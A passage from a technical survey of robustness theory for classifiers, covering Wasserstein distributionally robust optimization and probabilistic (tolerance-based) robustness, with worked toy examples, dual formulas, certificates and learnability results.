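The $W_1$ attacker can move the first six inputs and has 0.08 of its budget left. That is enough to move a probability mass of $0.08/1.4\approx0.057$ a distance of 1.4, which brings the error to 65.7%. The $W_2$ attacker can move the first five inputs and has 0.03 left, enough to move a mass of $0.03/1.44\approx0.021$ a distance of 1.2, so the error is 52.1%.

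The result depends on the average distance of the inputs nearest to an error, which Ho-Nguyen and Wright identify as the conditional value-at-risk of the distance to an error. The $W_1$ attacker can't push the error above a share $s$ if $s$ times the average distance of the nearest share $s$ of inputs is at least $r$. The nearest 70% of the toy inputs have an average distance of 0.8, and $0.7\times0.8=0.56$ is more than $r=0.5$, so the error stays below 70%. For the nearest 60%, the product is only 0.42, so the attacker can push the error above 60%.

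The $W_1$ risk can also distinguish between classifiers that have the same pointwise risk. With a pointwise budget of 0.1, the toy classifier has an adversarial risk of 0%, as does any classifier that keeps every input more than 0.1 from an error. A $W_1$ attacker with any positive radius can cause some additional error, because it can move a small fraction of the probability mass at the nearest input. For a small radius $r$, the worst-case error is the ordinary error plus $r/m$, where the margin $m$ is the distance from the threshold to the nearest correctly classified input. In the toy case this is $r/0.2$, or 5% at a radius of 0.01. Ho-Nguyen and Wright prove that on a finite dataset, minimizing the worst-case error at a small enough radius selects a classifier with the largest possible margin among those with the fewest ordinary errors.

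### The dual formula

Packing works because the 0-1 loss has only two values. For other losses, the standard tool is a duality theorem, which replaces the search over distributions with a search over a single number $\lambda$:

$$\sup_{Q:\,W_p(Q,D)\le r}\mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[\ell(h(x),y)\big]=\inf_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda r^p+\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\sup_z\big\{\ell(h(z),y)-\lambda\|z-x\|^p\big\}\Big]\Big\}.$$

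The attacker may now move each $x$ to any $z$, but incurs a penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of transport cost. The term $\lambda r^p$ is the penalty for using the whole budget.

One half of the theorem takes only a line. Let $Q$ be any shift within the budget, and pair each original $x$ with its replacement $z$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(h(z),y)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(h(z),y)-\lambda\|z-x\|^p\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\|z-x\|^p.$$

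The first term on the right is at most the expected supremum in the formula, and the second is at most $\lambda r^p$. Every $\lambda$ therefore gives an upper bound on the attacker's damage. The harder half of the proof shows that the lowest of these bounds equals the damage. *A Unified Wasserstein Distributional Robustness Framework for Adversarial Training* (Bui, Le and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual conditions. The loss must have a finite average and be upper semi-continuous. The cost must be lower semi-continuous (it can jump down at a point but not up) and zero only when the input does not move.

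For the 0-1 loss, the attacker facing a price has a simple choice at each input. Moving an input to an error at distance $d$ gains 1 and costs $\lambda d^p$, so the inner supremum is $\max\{0,\,1-\lambda d^p\}$. In the toy case with $W_1$, the best price is $\lambda=1/1.4$, and the bound is

$$\frac{0.5}{1.4}+0.1\sum_{d<1.4}\Big(1-\frac{d}{1.4}\Big)=0.357+0.300=65.7\%.$$

At this value of $\lambda$, the penalty for moving the input at 1.4 equals the gain, which is why the attacker is willing to move only part of its probability mass. With $W_2$, the best $\lambda$ is $1/1.2^2$, and the two terms are 0.174 and 0.347, for a total of 52.1%. A poorly chosen $\lambda$ still gives a valid bound, such as 70% for $W_1$ with $\lambda=1$.

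### Training at a fixed price

Sinha and colleagues built a training method on this formula. For a neural network, minimizing the worst-case loss at a prescribed radius is intractable, so they fix the price and let the radius be whatever results. They train the network to minimize

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\varphi_\lambda(x,y)\big],\qquad \varphi_\lambda(x,y)=\sup_z\big\{\ell(h(z),y)-\lambda\,c(z,x)\big\},$$

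where $c(z,x)$ is the cost of moving $x$ to $z$, typically the squared distance. In each round, the algorithm draws a training example, searches for the $z$ that maximizes the expression in braces, and adjusts the network to reduce the loss at that $z$.

This resembles ordinary adversarial training with a penalty in place of a hard limit, but the penalty can make the search for the worst-case input far easier. Suppose the loss is smooth in the input, meaning its gradient changes by at most $L$ per unit of movement. In one dimension, the loss then curves upward at a rate of at most $L$. If the transport cost curves upward at a rate of at least 1, subtracting $\lambda$ times the cost leaves a curvature of at most $L-\lambda$. When $\lambda$ is larger than $L$, the curvature is negative everywhere, so the function has a single peak, which gradient ascent finds quickly.

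With the logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-z})$ on the toy inputs, the attacker maximizes the loss minus a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}(z-x)^2$ for moving an input from $x$ to $z$. The second derivative of the loss never exceeds 1/4, so this objective is strictly concave in $z$ for any $\lambda$ above 1/4. At $\lambda=1$, the attacker moves the input at 0.2 by about 0.60 and the input at 2.0 by only about 0.13.

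With a hard limit $\epsilon$ and no penalty, the inner function can have many peaks. Sinha and colleagues prove that finding the worst perturbation is NP-hard for networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and have a sharp corner at zero. They recommend smooth units instead. They show that, with smooth losses and a large enough penalty, training approaches a stationary point (where the gradient of the training objective is zero) at the same rate as ordinary training. Each run took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, about the same as other forms of adversarial training.

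A high penalty means the attacker barely moves the data, so the theory covers only small amounts of robustness. In experiments on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the method matched or beat the other defenses against small pointwise attacks but did worse against large ones. Bui and colleagues tried it against the usual pointwise attacks on image classifiers and could not get reasonable accuracy.

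Bui and colleagues attribute part of the problem to keeping the penalty $\lambda$ fixed. With $\lambda$ fixed, the best perturbation of each input depends only on that input, and the shared budget no longer enters the calculation. Their method adjusts $\lambda$ during training. If perturbations use less than the budget on average, $\lambda$ falls and the attacker moves inputs farther; if they use more, $\lambda$ rises. Applied to the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, this raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a standard gradient-based attack from 46.0% to 48.9%, with clean accuracy unchanged at 86.4%. That attack was pointwise, so the result is evidence that a shared budget helps training, but it is little evidence of how the networks would do against an attacker with a shared budget.

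### What the certificate covers

Sinha and colleagues also provide a certificate for the trained network. Let $B$ be the allowed average cost, which is $r^2$ when the cost is squared distance. With high probability over the draw of $n$ training examples,

$$\sup_{Q\text{ within average cost }B}\mathbb{E}_Q\big[\ell(h(x),y)\big]\;\le\;\lambda B+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\varphi_\lambda(x_i,y_i)+\Delta_n.$$

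The first two terms are the dual formula applied to the training set. The error term $\Delta_n$ accounts for the difference between the training set and the distribution it came from. It shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ but grows with the network's complexity. The bound holds for every $B$ and is tightest when $B$ equals the average transport cost of the attacker's perturbations under penalty $\lambda$.

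Sinha and colleagues concede that the error term $\Delta_n$ may make the bound too large to use where security is critical, and they leave it out when they plot the certificate against measured losses. As an alternative, they apply the dual formula directly to a test set, which needs no error term but covers only shifts of those test examples.

Even a tight certificate bounds only the average loss. Suppose it guarantees that the worst-case average cross-entropy loss on 10,000 test images is at most 0.01. The losses then add up to at most 100. A wrong prediction gives the correct label a probability of at most one half, so its loss is at least $\log 2\approx0.69$. The guarantee therefore allows as many as 144 of the images to be vulnerable to attack, and it doesn't show which ones.

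A separate calculation with the same mathematics can produce a guarantee for a single input. No $z$ within cost $B$ of $x$ can have a loss above $\varphi_\lambda(x,y)+\lambda B$. If this bound is below 0.69, the prediction can't change. But the calculated $\varphi_\lambda$ has to be the true maximum, and a search is guaranteed to find it only if the function has a single peak. On MNIST, Sinha and colleagues found the required curvature for 98% of the training examples. For the other 2%, the search might have stopped at a lower peak, which would make the calculated bound too small.

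### Small budgets and gradients

For small radii, there is a simpler approximation. Write $V(r)$ for the worst-case expected loss at radius $r$, so that $V(0)$ is the ordinary risk. Bai and colleagues adapt a theorem by Bartl and colleagues (2021) to obtain, for $p>1$,

$$V(r)=V(0)+r\,\Big(\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\nabla_x\ell(h(x),y)\big\|_*^{\,q}\Big)^{1/q}+o(r),\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1.$$

The gradient $\nabla_x\ell$ measures how fast the loss changes as the input moves, and $o(r)$ is an error that becomes negligible relative to $r$ as $r$ shrinks. The star marks the dual norm, which gives the fastest possible increase in loss per unit of movement. For Euclidean distance, this rate is the length of the gradient.

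For $p=\infty$, $q$ is 1, so the damage depends on the average of the gradient sizes, and the attacker moves every input by the full $r$. For $p=2$, $q$ is also 2, so the damage depends on their root mean square, and the attacker moves each input in proportion to its gradient. Suppose one input in ten has a gradient of size 10 and the rest have gradients of zero. The average is 1 and the root mean square is about 3.2. The $W_2$ attacker moves only those inputs with nonzero gradients, each by about $3.2r$, and does about 3.2 times as much damage as the $W_\infty$ attacker.

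The loss in this formula must change gradually. The 0-1 loss doesn't, since its gradient is zero everywhere except at the decision boundary, where the loss jumps. Attackers who want errors must therefore follow a smoother loss, such as cross-entropy. But cross-entropy keeps rising after an image is misclassified, so an attacker following it uses budget to push misclassified images farther into error. With a shared budget, this leaves less for images that are still classified correctly. It doesn't hurt a pointwise attacker, who couldn't have used that budget on other images. Bai and colleagues instead attack with a loss that is zero on misclassified images, which leaves those images where they are.

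They also turn the expansion into an estimate of accuracy under attack. Let $A$ be the clean accuracy, $A_r$ the accuracy after the worst shift of radius $r$, and $M$ the average loss on images that the network already gets wrong. For small $r$, approximately,

$$\frac{A_r}{A}\;\ge\;\frac{M-V(r)}{M-V(0)}.$$

If the ordinary loss is 0.2, the worst-case loss is 0.7 and $M$ is 2.2, the network keeps at least about 75% of its clean accuracy. The estimate is quick to calculate, but it can't serve as a certificate at any particular radius, because it assumes that attacks within the radius rarely succeed and its error term has no stated size.

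### When robustness is a penalty on the weights

In some cases the approximation is exact at every radius. A linear classifier computes a score $w\cdot x+b$ and predicts from its sign. Its hinge loss is $\max\{0,\,1-y(w\cdot x+b)\}$, with $y$ equal to 1 or −1. For this loss and a $W_1$ attacker who can move inputs anywhere,

$$\sup_{Q:\,W_1(Q,D)\le r}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]=\mathbb{E}_D[\ell]+r\,\|w\|_*.$$

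Minimizing the right side is ordinary training with a penalty on large weights, a long-established technique called regularization. Ho-Nguyen and Wright list several earlier papers with similar results for hinge and logistic losses.

The toy case shows where the penalty comes from. With the score equal to $x$, the average hinge loss is 0.2. An attacker with radius 0.5 can move the input at 0.2 alone by 5 units in the wrong direction, although a short move would already have pushed it into error. This raises its loss by 5 and the average by 0.5, so the worst-case loss is 0.7. The pointwise attacker with budget 0.5 can raise the average only to 0.49.

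Khim and Loh make a related criticism. Their bound on the adversarial hinge loss applies the penalty $\epsilon\|w\|_*$ only to the share of training inputs that can have a positive loss after a perturbation. If a good robust linear classifier exists, that share is small, but the Wasserstein penalty still applies in full. They conclude that distributional robustness is a relatively conservative way to achieve pointwise robustness.

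Using the 0-1 loss removes the reward for pushing errors farther. Ho-Nguyen and Wright show that, for linear classifiers, minimizing the worst-case error over a $W_1$ ball is the same as minimizing

$$r\,\|w\|_*+\mathbb{E}\Big[\max\big\{0,\;1-\max\{0,\;y(w\cdot x+b)\}\big\}\Big].$$

The second term is the ramp loss, which equals 1 for every misclassified input, however badly misclassified. The size of the weights has the same role as $\lambda$ in the dual formula. The ramp loss is non-convex, so training could stop at a suboptimal solution, but standard methods appeared to find the best solution in numerical tests. On data with some wrong labels, the resulting classifiers were more reliable than those trained with the hinge loss, which a few extreme points can dominate.

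Researchers have recently worked out how far such reductions extend. Huang, Li and Mao (2025), in *When Wasserstein DRO Reduces Exactly*, ask when a worst-case problem over high-dimensional inputs is equivalent to one about the distribution of a single number, the loss. For a large family of risk measures, all those that never decrease when every loss increases, the answer is a condition on the loss $f$. There has to be a constant $k$ such that, for every input $x$ and every distance $t>0$,

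$$\sup_{\|u\|\le t} f(x+u)-f(x)=k\,t.$$

The attacker must be able to raise the loss at the same maximum rate from every starting point and over every distance. If $f$ is convex, it must be the maximum of equally steep linear functions. The absolute value of a linear score is one example. Huang and colleagues prove that no other losses allow the reduction for all these risk measures, and that the condition is still necessary if only one quantile of the loss matters. They use the result to find more cases where robust training is exactly regularization.

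The hinge loss fails this condition because it is flat for confidently correct inputs. The exact formula above still holds for it because that formula concerns only the expected loss and $W_1$. A deep network's loss typically flattens in the same way and rises at different rates in different places, so the gradient expansion is usually the best available substitute.

### Converting one risk into the other

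A defender who has measured adversarial risk can use it to bound the error after a distributional shift. Campi, Carè and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions*, prove that if the new distribution is within $W_1$ distance $\mu$ of the old one, then for any $R>0$,

$$\text{risk after the shift}\;\le\;\text{adversarial risk at budget }R+\frac{\mu}{R}.$$

To see why, pair every shifted input with its original. If an input that moved at most $R$ causes an error, a pointwise attacker with budget $R$ could have caused the same error. All other errors come from inputs that moved farther than $R$. Since the average move is at most $\mu$, at most a fraction $\mu/R$ of inputs can have moved that far.

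In the toy case, let $\mu=0.05$ and $R=0.5$. The adversarial risk is 20% and $\mu/R$ is 10%, so the error after the shift is at most 30%. The exact worst case is 17.5%, since the attacker can move all of the input at 0.2 and three quarters of the input at 0.4. The defender can choose $R$ to tighten the bound, and values just below 0.4 lower it to almost 22.5%. The bound is still loose because it counts every input within reach as a full error, even if moving it would use much of the budget. The dual formula with $\lambda=1/0.4$ subtracts a penalty for that use of the budget and gives exactly 17.5%.

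The gap can be larger. Campi and colleagues draw 500 random points from a disk of radius 1, take the smallest convex region that contains them, and ask how often a new point would fall outside it after a shift with $\mu=0.001$. The best of the 30 values of $R$ they try gives a bound of about 21%. When they use the whole budget to move the outermost points of the disk to its edge, about 7% of new points fall outside the region. They point out that this isn't the worst possible shift, so the worst-case risk may be higher than 7%.

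Their bound on adversarial risk can be calculated from the training data alone, by counting the training points whose surrounding region touches or crosses the learned predictor's boundary. Someone can therefore train a model without considering robustness and still calculate a guarantee for a shift specified afterward.

### Reweighting instead of moving

Another family of distributionally robust methods limits the shift by an $f$-divergence, such as the Kullback–Leibler or chi-squared divergence, which measures how much the probability of each input changes. With the usual divergences, the attacker can make existing inputs more or less common but can't create new ones. Sinha and colleagues therefore describe these methods as effective when the set of possible inputs is fixed. A Wasserstein ball also contains distributions with inputs that never occurred in the data.

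Such an attacker cannot cause any errors on the toy inputs, because the classifier labels all ten correctly and reweighting correct answers produces no errors. The $f$-divergence risk is therefore 0% at every radius, even though an input is only 0.2 from the threshold.

If the classifier already makes some errors, the attacker gives them more weight. Suppose a chi-squared limit caps the mean squared relative change in weight at 1. A classifier with 10% ordinary error can then reach 40%, because each misclassified input can count four times as much. One with 20% ordinary error can reach 60%, so the classifier with the lower ordinary error is still better. Ho-Nguyen and Wright report that Hu and colleagues (2018) found this to be a general problem. Robust training with an $f$-divergence led to the same classifiers as ordinary training, so Hu and colleagues proposed a different set of allowed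 distributions.

Reweighting can change the share of each class, but the Wasserstein attacker of Sinha and colleagues can't, because their formulation makes the distance between examples with different labels infinite. If spam rises from 40% to 60% of email from one month to the next, the two months' distributions are infinitely far apart, even if every message looks familiar.

### Who has an average budget?

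An average budget may be easiest to justify when there is no attacker. A training set is a finite sample, and the inputs a system later receives will differ from it somewhat. Some will be close to a training example and others far from all of them, so limiting the average distance is more natural than limiting the largest. Bai and colleagues derive guarantees for new data from accuracy on a test set, using known rates at which samples approach their source distribution.

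Some attackers also have a fixed number of hours or queries to divide among inputs, and would do well to start with the inputs that are easiest to attack, as in the packing solution. An average budget can also describe an attacker who is rarely present, since changing 1% of inputs by a distance of 50 uses the same $W_1$ budget as changing all of them by 0.5. But treating these as equivalent is questionable when a change of 0.5 would go unnoticed and one of 50 would turn the input into nonsense.

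This is the main argument against the model. The limits on an attack often apply to each item separately. An altered photograph has to get past whoever looks at it, and a malicious program has to run. A badly distorted photograph is just as conspicuous if a thousand others are left untouched. Separate attackers also don't share a budget, so what one leaves unused isn't available to the others. The assumption that labels stay the same is also less plausible when inputs move far. The $W_1$ attacker in the toy case moves some inputs by 1.4, nearly three times the pointwise budget, and the calculation counts each of these as an error even if the correct label has changed.

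Natural shifts don't always fit an average budget either. A dirty lens or a new camera tends to alter every picture by a moderate amount, which is closer to a pointwise limit. A harmless change can also be large under the distance measure, as with the one-pixel sideways shift. A radius big enough to include such changes also includes deliberate attacks of the same average size, and the worst of those may be nothing like the changes a camera causes.

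Direct measurements of real shifts are scarce, but Campi and colleagues give one in an application to aircraft safety. NASA flew a remotely piloted model aircraft, built at 5.5% scale, on 16 flights in which it stalled and recovered. The flights were nominally identical but differed considerably. Campi and colleagues trained a predictor of the aircraft's lift on 12 flights and tested it on the other four. They describe the differences between flights with an ellipsoid around each data point. The ellipsoid typically contains the deviations and is wider when the aircraft is slipping more to one side, so it amounts to a pointwise budget that varies with the input.

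Allowing for the ellipsoids in training made the predicted range of lift 18% wider. The share of measurements from the four new flights that fell outside the range dropped from 1.92% to 0.34%, and the upper bound on adversarial risk fell from 12% to about 3%. The deviations on these flights are bounded, so they would also satisfy some average limit. But an average limit would allow a few measurements to land far outside the ellipsoids, and a predictor built to withstand that would need an even wider range.

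## Theory of robustness to most perturbations

Wasserstein DRO relaxes the pointwise perturbation budget but still measures risk in the worst case. Another approach keeps the budget and allows a classifier to fail on some perturbations, as long as they are unlikely. This requires a probability distribution $P$ over perturbations, and the usefulness of the resulting guarantees depends on how well $P$ is chosen.

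### Averages that lean toward the worst case

Rice and colleagues replace the average loss over perturbations with its $L^q$ norm:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\big(\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim P}\big[\ell(h(x+\delta),y)^q\big]\big)^{1/q}\Big].$$

At $q=1$ this is the average-case risk. Higher powers give large losses more weight, so as $q$ grows the norm approaches the largest loss, excluding losses that occur with probability zero. Under the 0-1 loss, an input that fails with probability $s$ contributes $s^{1/q}$. For the ten toy inputs with uniform noise, the risk is 4% at $q=1$, 8.6% at $q=2$ and 16.8% at $q=10$, approaching the adversarial risk of 20%.

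The exponentially tilted loss uses an exponential instead of a power:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\tfrac1t\log\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim P}\big[e^{t\,\ell(h(x+\delta),y)}\big]\Big].$$

It approaches the average as $t$ falls to zero, and as $t$ grows it approaches the same limit as the $L^q$ norm. The toy risk is 5.7% at $t=1$ and 16.5% at $t=10$.

Robey and colleagues object that neither $q$ nor $t$ has a clear meaning. An input that fails on one perturbation in a million counts as 25% of an error at $q=10$ and 87% at $q=100$, and a user cannot tell from the application which is right. They also report that the $L^q$ norm is hard to compute during training and that the gradients of the tilted loss become unstable when $t$ is large.

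### Ignoring a fixed share of perturbations

Their alternative starts from another way of writing the maximum, called its epigraph form. The maximum loss is the smallest number $u$ that no perturbation exceeds:

$$\sup_{\delta}\ell(h(x+\delta),y)=\min\big\{u:\ \ell(h(x+\delta),y)\le u\ \text{ for every allowed }\delta\big\}.$$

Replacing "every" with "all but a share $\rho$" gives the $\rho$-essential supremum:

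$$\rho\text{-}\operatorname{ess\,sup}_{\delta\sim P}\,\ell(h(x+\delta),y)=\inf\big\{u:\ \Pr_{\delta\sim P}[\ell(h(x+\delta),y)>u]\le\rho\big\}.$$

Financial analysts call the same quantity value at risk. With the 0-1 loss, averaging it over inputs gives the probabilistic risk $R_\rho(h)$.

Robey and colleagues state that $\rho=1/2$ recovers the average case if the noise is symmetric, because its mean and median then coincide. But the two risks depend on the mean and median of the loss, which can differ even when the noise is symmetric. In the toy example, the noise is symmetric, but the average-case error is 4% and the risk at $\rho=1/2$ is 0%.

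The $\rho$-essential supremum is also hard to minimize, so they train with conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss over the worst share $\rho$ of perturbations. It is never smaller than the $\rho$-essential supremum, and it has a convenient formula:

$$\min_{\alpha}\Big\{\alpha+\frac1\rho\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim P}\big[\max\{0,\ \ell(h(x+\delta),y)-\alpha\}\big]\Big\}.$$

This is convex in $\alpha$ for any network, so finding the best $\alpha$ is easy. For each training example, the algorithm draws 20 random perturbations rather than searching for a worst one, adjusts $\alpha$ in small steps, and then updates the network using only the losses above $\alpha$.

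For an input that fails with probability $s$, the CVaR of the 0-1 loss is $\min\{s/\rho,\,1\}$. At $\rho=0.2$, the toy input at 0.2 counts as a full error and the input at 0.4 as half an error, so the risk is 15% instead of 10%.

In practice, the tolerance $\rho$ used in training only loosely represents the share of perturbations on which the model may fail. A sample of twenty perturbations contains, on average, only 0.2 from the worst 1%. Robey and colleagues suspect that training is unstable at small $\rho$, and they found that larger values often produced better results even when testing at a strict tolerance. They chose $\rho$ from a list that went up to 4, although a share can't exceed 1.

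### Zero tolerance is weaker than the worst case

At $\rho=0$, the definition gives the essential supremum, the smallest number that the loss exceeds with probability zero. This number can be lower than the maximum loss. Suppose a toy input sits exactly 0.5 above the threshold. Uniform noise between −0.5 and 0.5 equals −0.5 with probability zero, so the input passes at zero tolerance, but an attacker with a budget of 0.5 can choose −0.5 and make it fail.

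*It Begins with a Boundary* (Bungert, García Trillos and colleagues, 2023) gives a starker example. The data consist of one point from each class, and the classifier separates them with a straight boundary halfway between, beyond the reach of the noise. If the classifier's answer is then changed only at the first data point, it gets half of the data wrong without any perturbation. Its zero-tolerance risk is still 0%, because noise almost never leaves the point where it was.

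Digital inputs can take only finitely many values, so under uniform noise every failure has some positive probability, but that probability can be extremely small. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 color values, and changing each by up to 8 brightness steps in either direction gives about $10^{3780}$ possible perturbations. Random testing has almost no chance of finding a failure that occurs on only a few of them.

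The distinction disappears for the best possible classifier under mild assumptions. Bungert and colleagues prove that if the noise is uniform on a ball and the classifier can be any Borel region, the lowest achievable risk is the same at zero tolerance as against a pointwise attacker, and the lowest achievable CVaR risk approaches this value as $\rho$ falls to zero. Robey and colleagues' claim that a small tolerance approaches the worst case therefore holds for the optimum, but not for every trained classifier.

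### The accuracy trade-off

Robey and colleagues claim that allowing a tolerance nearly eliminates the extra risk from requiring robustness in high dimensions. They prove this for a linear classifier and two Gaussian classes with opposite means and independent coordinates of equal variance. The noise is uniform on a Euclidean ball of radius $\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is less than the distance from the origin to each mean. For any fixed tolerance $\rho$ between 0 and 1/2, the lowest probabilistic risk exceeds the lowest ordinary risk by an amount that shrinks like $1/\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. At $\rho=0$ the difference doesn't shrink.

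The reason is that random noise in many dimensions hardly moves an input toward any particular boundary. In all but a share $\rho$ of draws, the movement toward a flat boundary is less than approximately

$$v_\rho=\frac{\epsilon\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\rho)}{\sqrt d},$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the quantile function of the standard normal distribution. With $d=3072$ and $\rho=0.01$, this is about 4% of $\epsilon$. Even at a tolerance of one in a million it is under 9%. An attacker who knows the boundary can use all of $\epsilon$.

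The theorem also compares two kinds of error rather than two classifiers. Suppose the classes are equally common, their means are at distance 2 from the origin, the standard deviation in each direction is 1, and $\epsilon=1$. The same linear classifier is then optimal under all three definitions, so choosing the adversarially robust classifier does not reduce clean accuracy. Its ordinary error is 2.3%, its probabilistic risk at $\rho=0.01$ is 2.5% in 3,072 dimensions, and its adversarial risk is 15.9%. When one class is more common, the optimal classifiers differ, and there is a trade-off between clean accuracy and adversarial robustness.

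The mathematical result still holds, but it is weak evidence that tolerating failures on some perturbations solves the trade-off between accuracy and security. The trade-off shrinks because the robustness requirement becomes much easier to meet.

### Learning from a limited sample

For ordinary risk, the number of examples a learner needs to do nearly as well as the best classifier in a given class depends on the class's VC dimension. This is the largest number of inputs that classifiers in the class can label in every possible combination. If it is finite, a learner can do nearly as well as the best classifier by picking the one in the class with the fewest errors on a large enough sample. Such a learner is called proper because it always returns a member of the class.

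Robey and colleagues describe a class of classifiers that can be learned from fewer examples if errors on a small fraction of each neighborhood are tolerated. The class is defined on about $\log_2(1/\rho_0)$ widely separated neighborhoods, for some small $\rho_0$. Every classifier in it answers 1 nearly everywhere but has tiny patches of wrong answers in some of the neighborhoods, and each combination of neighborhoods is represented by some classifier. Against an attacker, the learner must work out which neighborhoods contain patches. At any tolerance between $\rho_0$ and $1-\rho_0$, the patches are too small to matter, and a constant number of examples is enough. When $\rho_0$ is one in a million, the VC dimension falls from at least 21 against an attacker to 1 at these tolerances.

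They summarize this by saying that probabilistically robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning. Their theorem shows this only for *some* classes, and *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* proves that it is false for others. With uniform noise on a ball, and for any tolerance below 1, there is a class with VC dimension at most 1 that no proper learner can learn under $R_\rho$. The main step of the proof constructs a class for any given sample size. For every proper learner, there is a data distribution on which some classifier has zero risk, but with probability at least 1/7 the learner returns one with risk above 1/8.

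Both theorems are correct, since each is only a claim that a certain class exists. A tolerance can still reduce the number of examples needed, but it doesn't do so in general.

The difficulty comes from the sharp threshold, where a tiny change in an input's failure probability $s$ can turn a pass into a complete failure. *On Proper Learnability* proves that if the loss instead changes gradually with $s$, minimizing its average on the sample works for every class with finite VC dimension. One such loss is $\min\{s/\rho,\,1\}$, which is the CVaR of the 0-1 loss. The training surrogate is therefore learnable in cases where the original criterion is not. The bound on the number of examples grows slightly faster than $1/\rho^2$, so reducing the tolerance $\rho$ from 1% to 0.1% multiplies the bound by more than 100.

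A learner can also keep the sharp threshold if it trains at a stricter tolerance than the one it has to meet. For example, by minimizing the sample risk at a tolerance of 1%, it can do nearly as well at 2% as the best classifier does at 1%. The proof uses a loss that rises gradually between the two thresholds, from 0 at a failure probability of 1% to 1 at 2%.

### Classifiers that are wrong on the data

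Because the threshold is sharp, the fault in Bungert and colleagues' two-point example can also occur at positive tolerances, where it no longer depends on sets of probability zero. If the toy classifier also gives the wrong answer within 0.005 of each of the ten inputs, it mislabels every unperturbed input and its ordinary risk is 100%. But noise seldom lands in such short intervals. The input at 0.4 is misclassified on 14% of draws, and the inputs beyond it on at most 5%. Only the input at 0.2 exceeds the tolerance $\rho=0.2$, so the probabilistic risk is still 10%.

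Such a classifier is unlikely to come out of ordinary network training, and the CIFAR-10 network that Robey and colleagues trained labeled 93.8% of clean test images correctly. Still, a definition of robustness should not give it a good score. Bungert and colleagues fix the definition by counting an input as a failure if the classifier gets it wrong without noise *or* fails on too many perturbations:

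$$\widetilde R_\rho(h)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max\big\{\mathbf{1}\{h(x)\ne y\},\ \mathbf{1}\{\Pr_{\delta\sim P}[h(x+\delta)\ne y]>\rho\}\big\}\Big].$$

This risk equals the ordinary risk plus the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but around which it makes too many errors. Those inputs must lie near a decision boundary, so the second term acts as a measure of the boundary's length. If the boundary is smooth, the term divided by the noise radius approaches the boundary's length as the radius shrinks, weighted more heavily where data are dense. The corrected method is therefore ordinary training with a penalty on long boundaries. Adversarial risk splits into the same two parts, but with a stricter second term.

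A tolerance can also make it hard to prove that an optimal classifier exists. In the earlier four-input example, every classifier had an adversarial risk of at least 25% at $\epsilon=0.5$ because inputs of opposite classes lay at 0 and 0.8. With uniform noise, a threshold at 0.4 misclassifies each of these two inputs on only 10% of draws, so both pass at $\rho=0.1$. In two or more dimensions, there are many ways to divide the region where the perturbations of such inputs overlap, some of them very jagged. Bungert and colleagues show that a sequence of ever finer divisions can approach a limit that is not a classifier. They proved that an optimal classifier always exists for CVaR, but could not prove this for the sharp threshold.

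They also correct the claim that probabilistic robustness interpolates between ordinary and adversarial risk. In its CVaR form, the original definition equals the average-case risk at $\rho=1$, but it does not equal the ordinary risk for any $\rho$ because it does not evaluate the loss at the clean input. The corrected form approaches the ordinary risk as $\rho$ grows far beyond 1, because the penalty on correctly classified inputs is then $s/\rho$, which tends to zero.

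### Who chooses the noise?

All of these results take $P$ as given. According to *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, earlier work assumes that the distribution is known and fixed, and leaves whoever assesses the system to justify it for each application, which is often infeasible. Researchers usually use uniform or Gaussian noise, which is convenient for illustration but not measured from any real source.

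An engineer can measure the noise of a particular camera, but the noise may depend on the image. It can be stronger in dark areas, so a distribution measured in daylight may be wrong at night. Motion blur also varies, depending on how fast an object is moving.

If the real perturbation distribution is within total variation distance $\eta$ of the assumed one, each input's failure probability changes by at most $\eta$. With $\eta=0.05$, an input that passes at a tolerance of 1% could fail on up to 6% of real perturbations. But in high dimensions, noise distributions that look alike can have a total variation distance close to 1, the maximum. In 3,072 dimensions, for example, uniform noise in a ball of radius 1.01 lands inside the ball of radius 1 about five times in $10^{14}$. Never failing under noise from the smaller ball therefore guarantees almost nothing about the larger one, although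 a real network may well behave similarly on both.

Experiments suggest that the problem also arises in practice. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* compares robustness scores under fixed Gaussian, uniform or Laplace noise with accuracy under corruptions such as motion blur, brightness changes and JPEG compression. The scores were often too high to show how fragile a model was, especially for adversarially trained models.

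A defender who doesn't know $P$ can still train against the worst case. *On Proper Learnability* proves that, with enough examples, a learner that minimizes adversarial risk on its sample has a probabilistic risk at most slightly above the best adversarial risk in its class. This holds for any fixed noise distribution within the budget, even if the learner doesn't know it. However, the best adversarial risk may be much higher than the best probabilistic risk.

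### The worst distribution in a family

Another response is to consider many distributions and report the worst result. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* defines the score of an input as

$$\inf_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\ \Pr_{\delta\sim P}\big[h(x+\delta)=y\big],$$

where $\mathcal P$ is a set of distributions that stay within the pointwise budget. The average score is never higher than the score under any single member of $\mathcal P$ and never lower than robust accuracy.

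Accuracy under the worst noise distribution in $\mathcal P$ can equal robust accuracy or exceed it, depending on $\mathcal P$. The two are equal if $\mathcal P$ includes the distributions that always produce one fixed perturbation and the distribution can be chosen separately for each input, because the worst distribution then puts all its probability on a successful attack whenever one exists. If every input must share the same distribution, the noise can do no more damage than an attacker who must use one perturbation for all inputs.

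Between these extremes, suppose $\mathcal P$ contains every distribution whose density is at most $k$ times that of uniform noise. The worst of these distributions puts as much probability on failures as the cap allows, so an input that fails with probability $s$ under uniform noise can fail with probability $\min\{ks,\,1\}$. This worst-case probability is CVaR at $\rho=1/k$. Training with CVaR at a tolerance of 0.2 therefore protects against every distribution that makes no perturbation more than five times as likely as it is under uniform noise.

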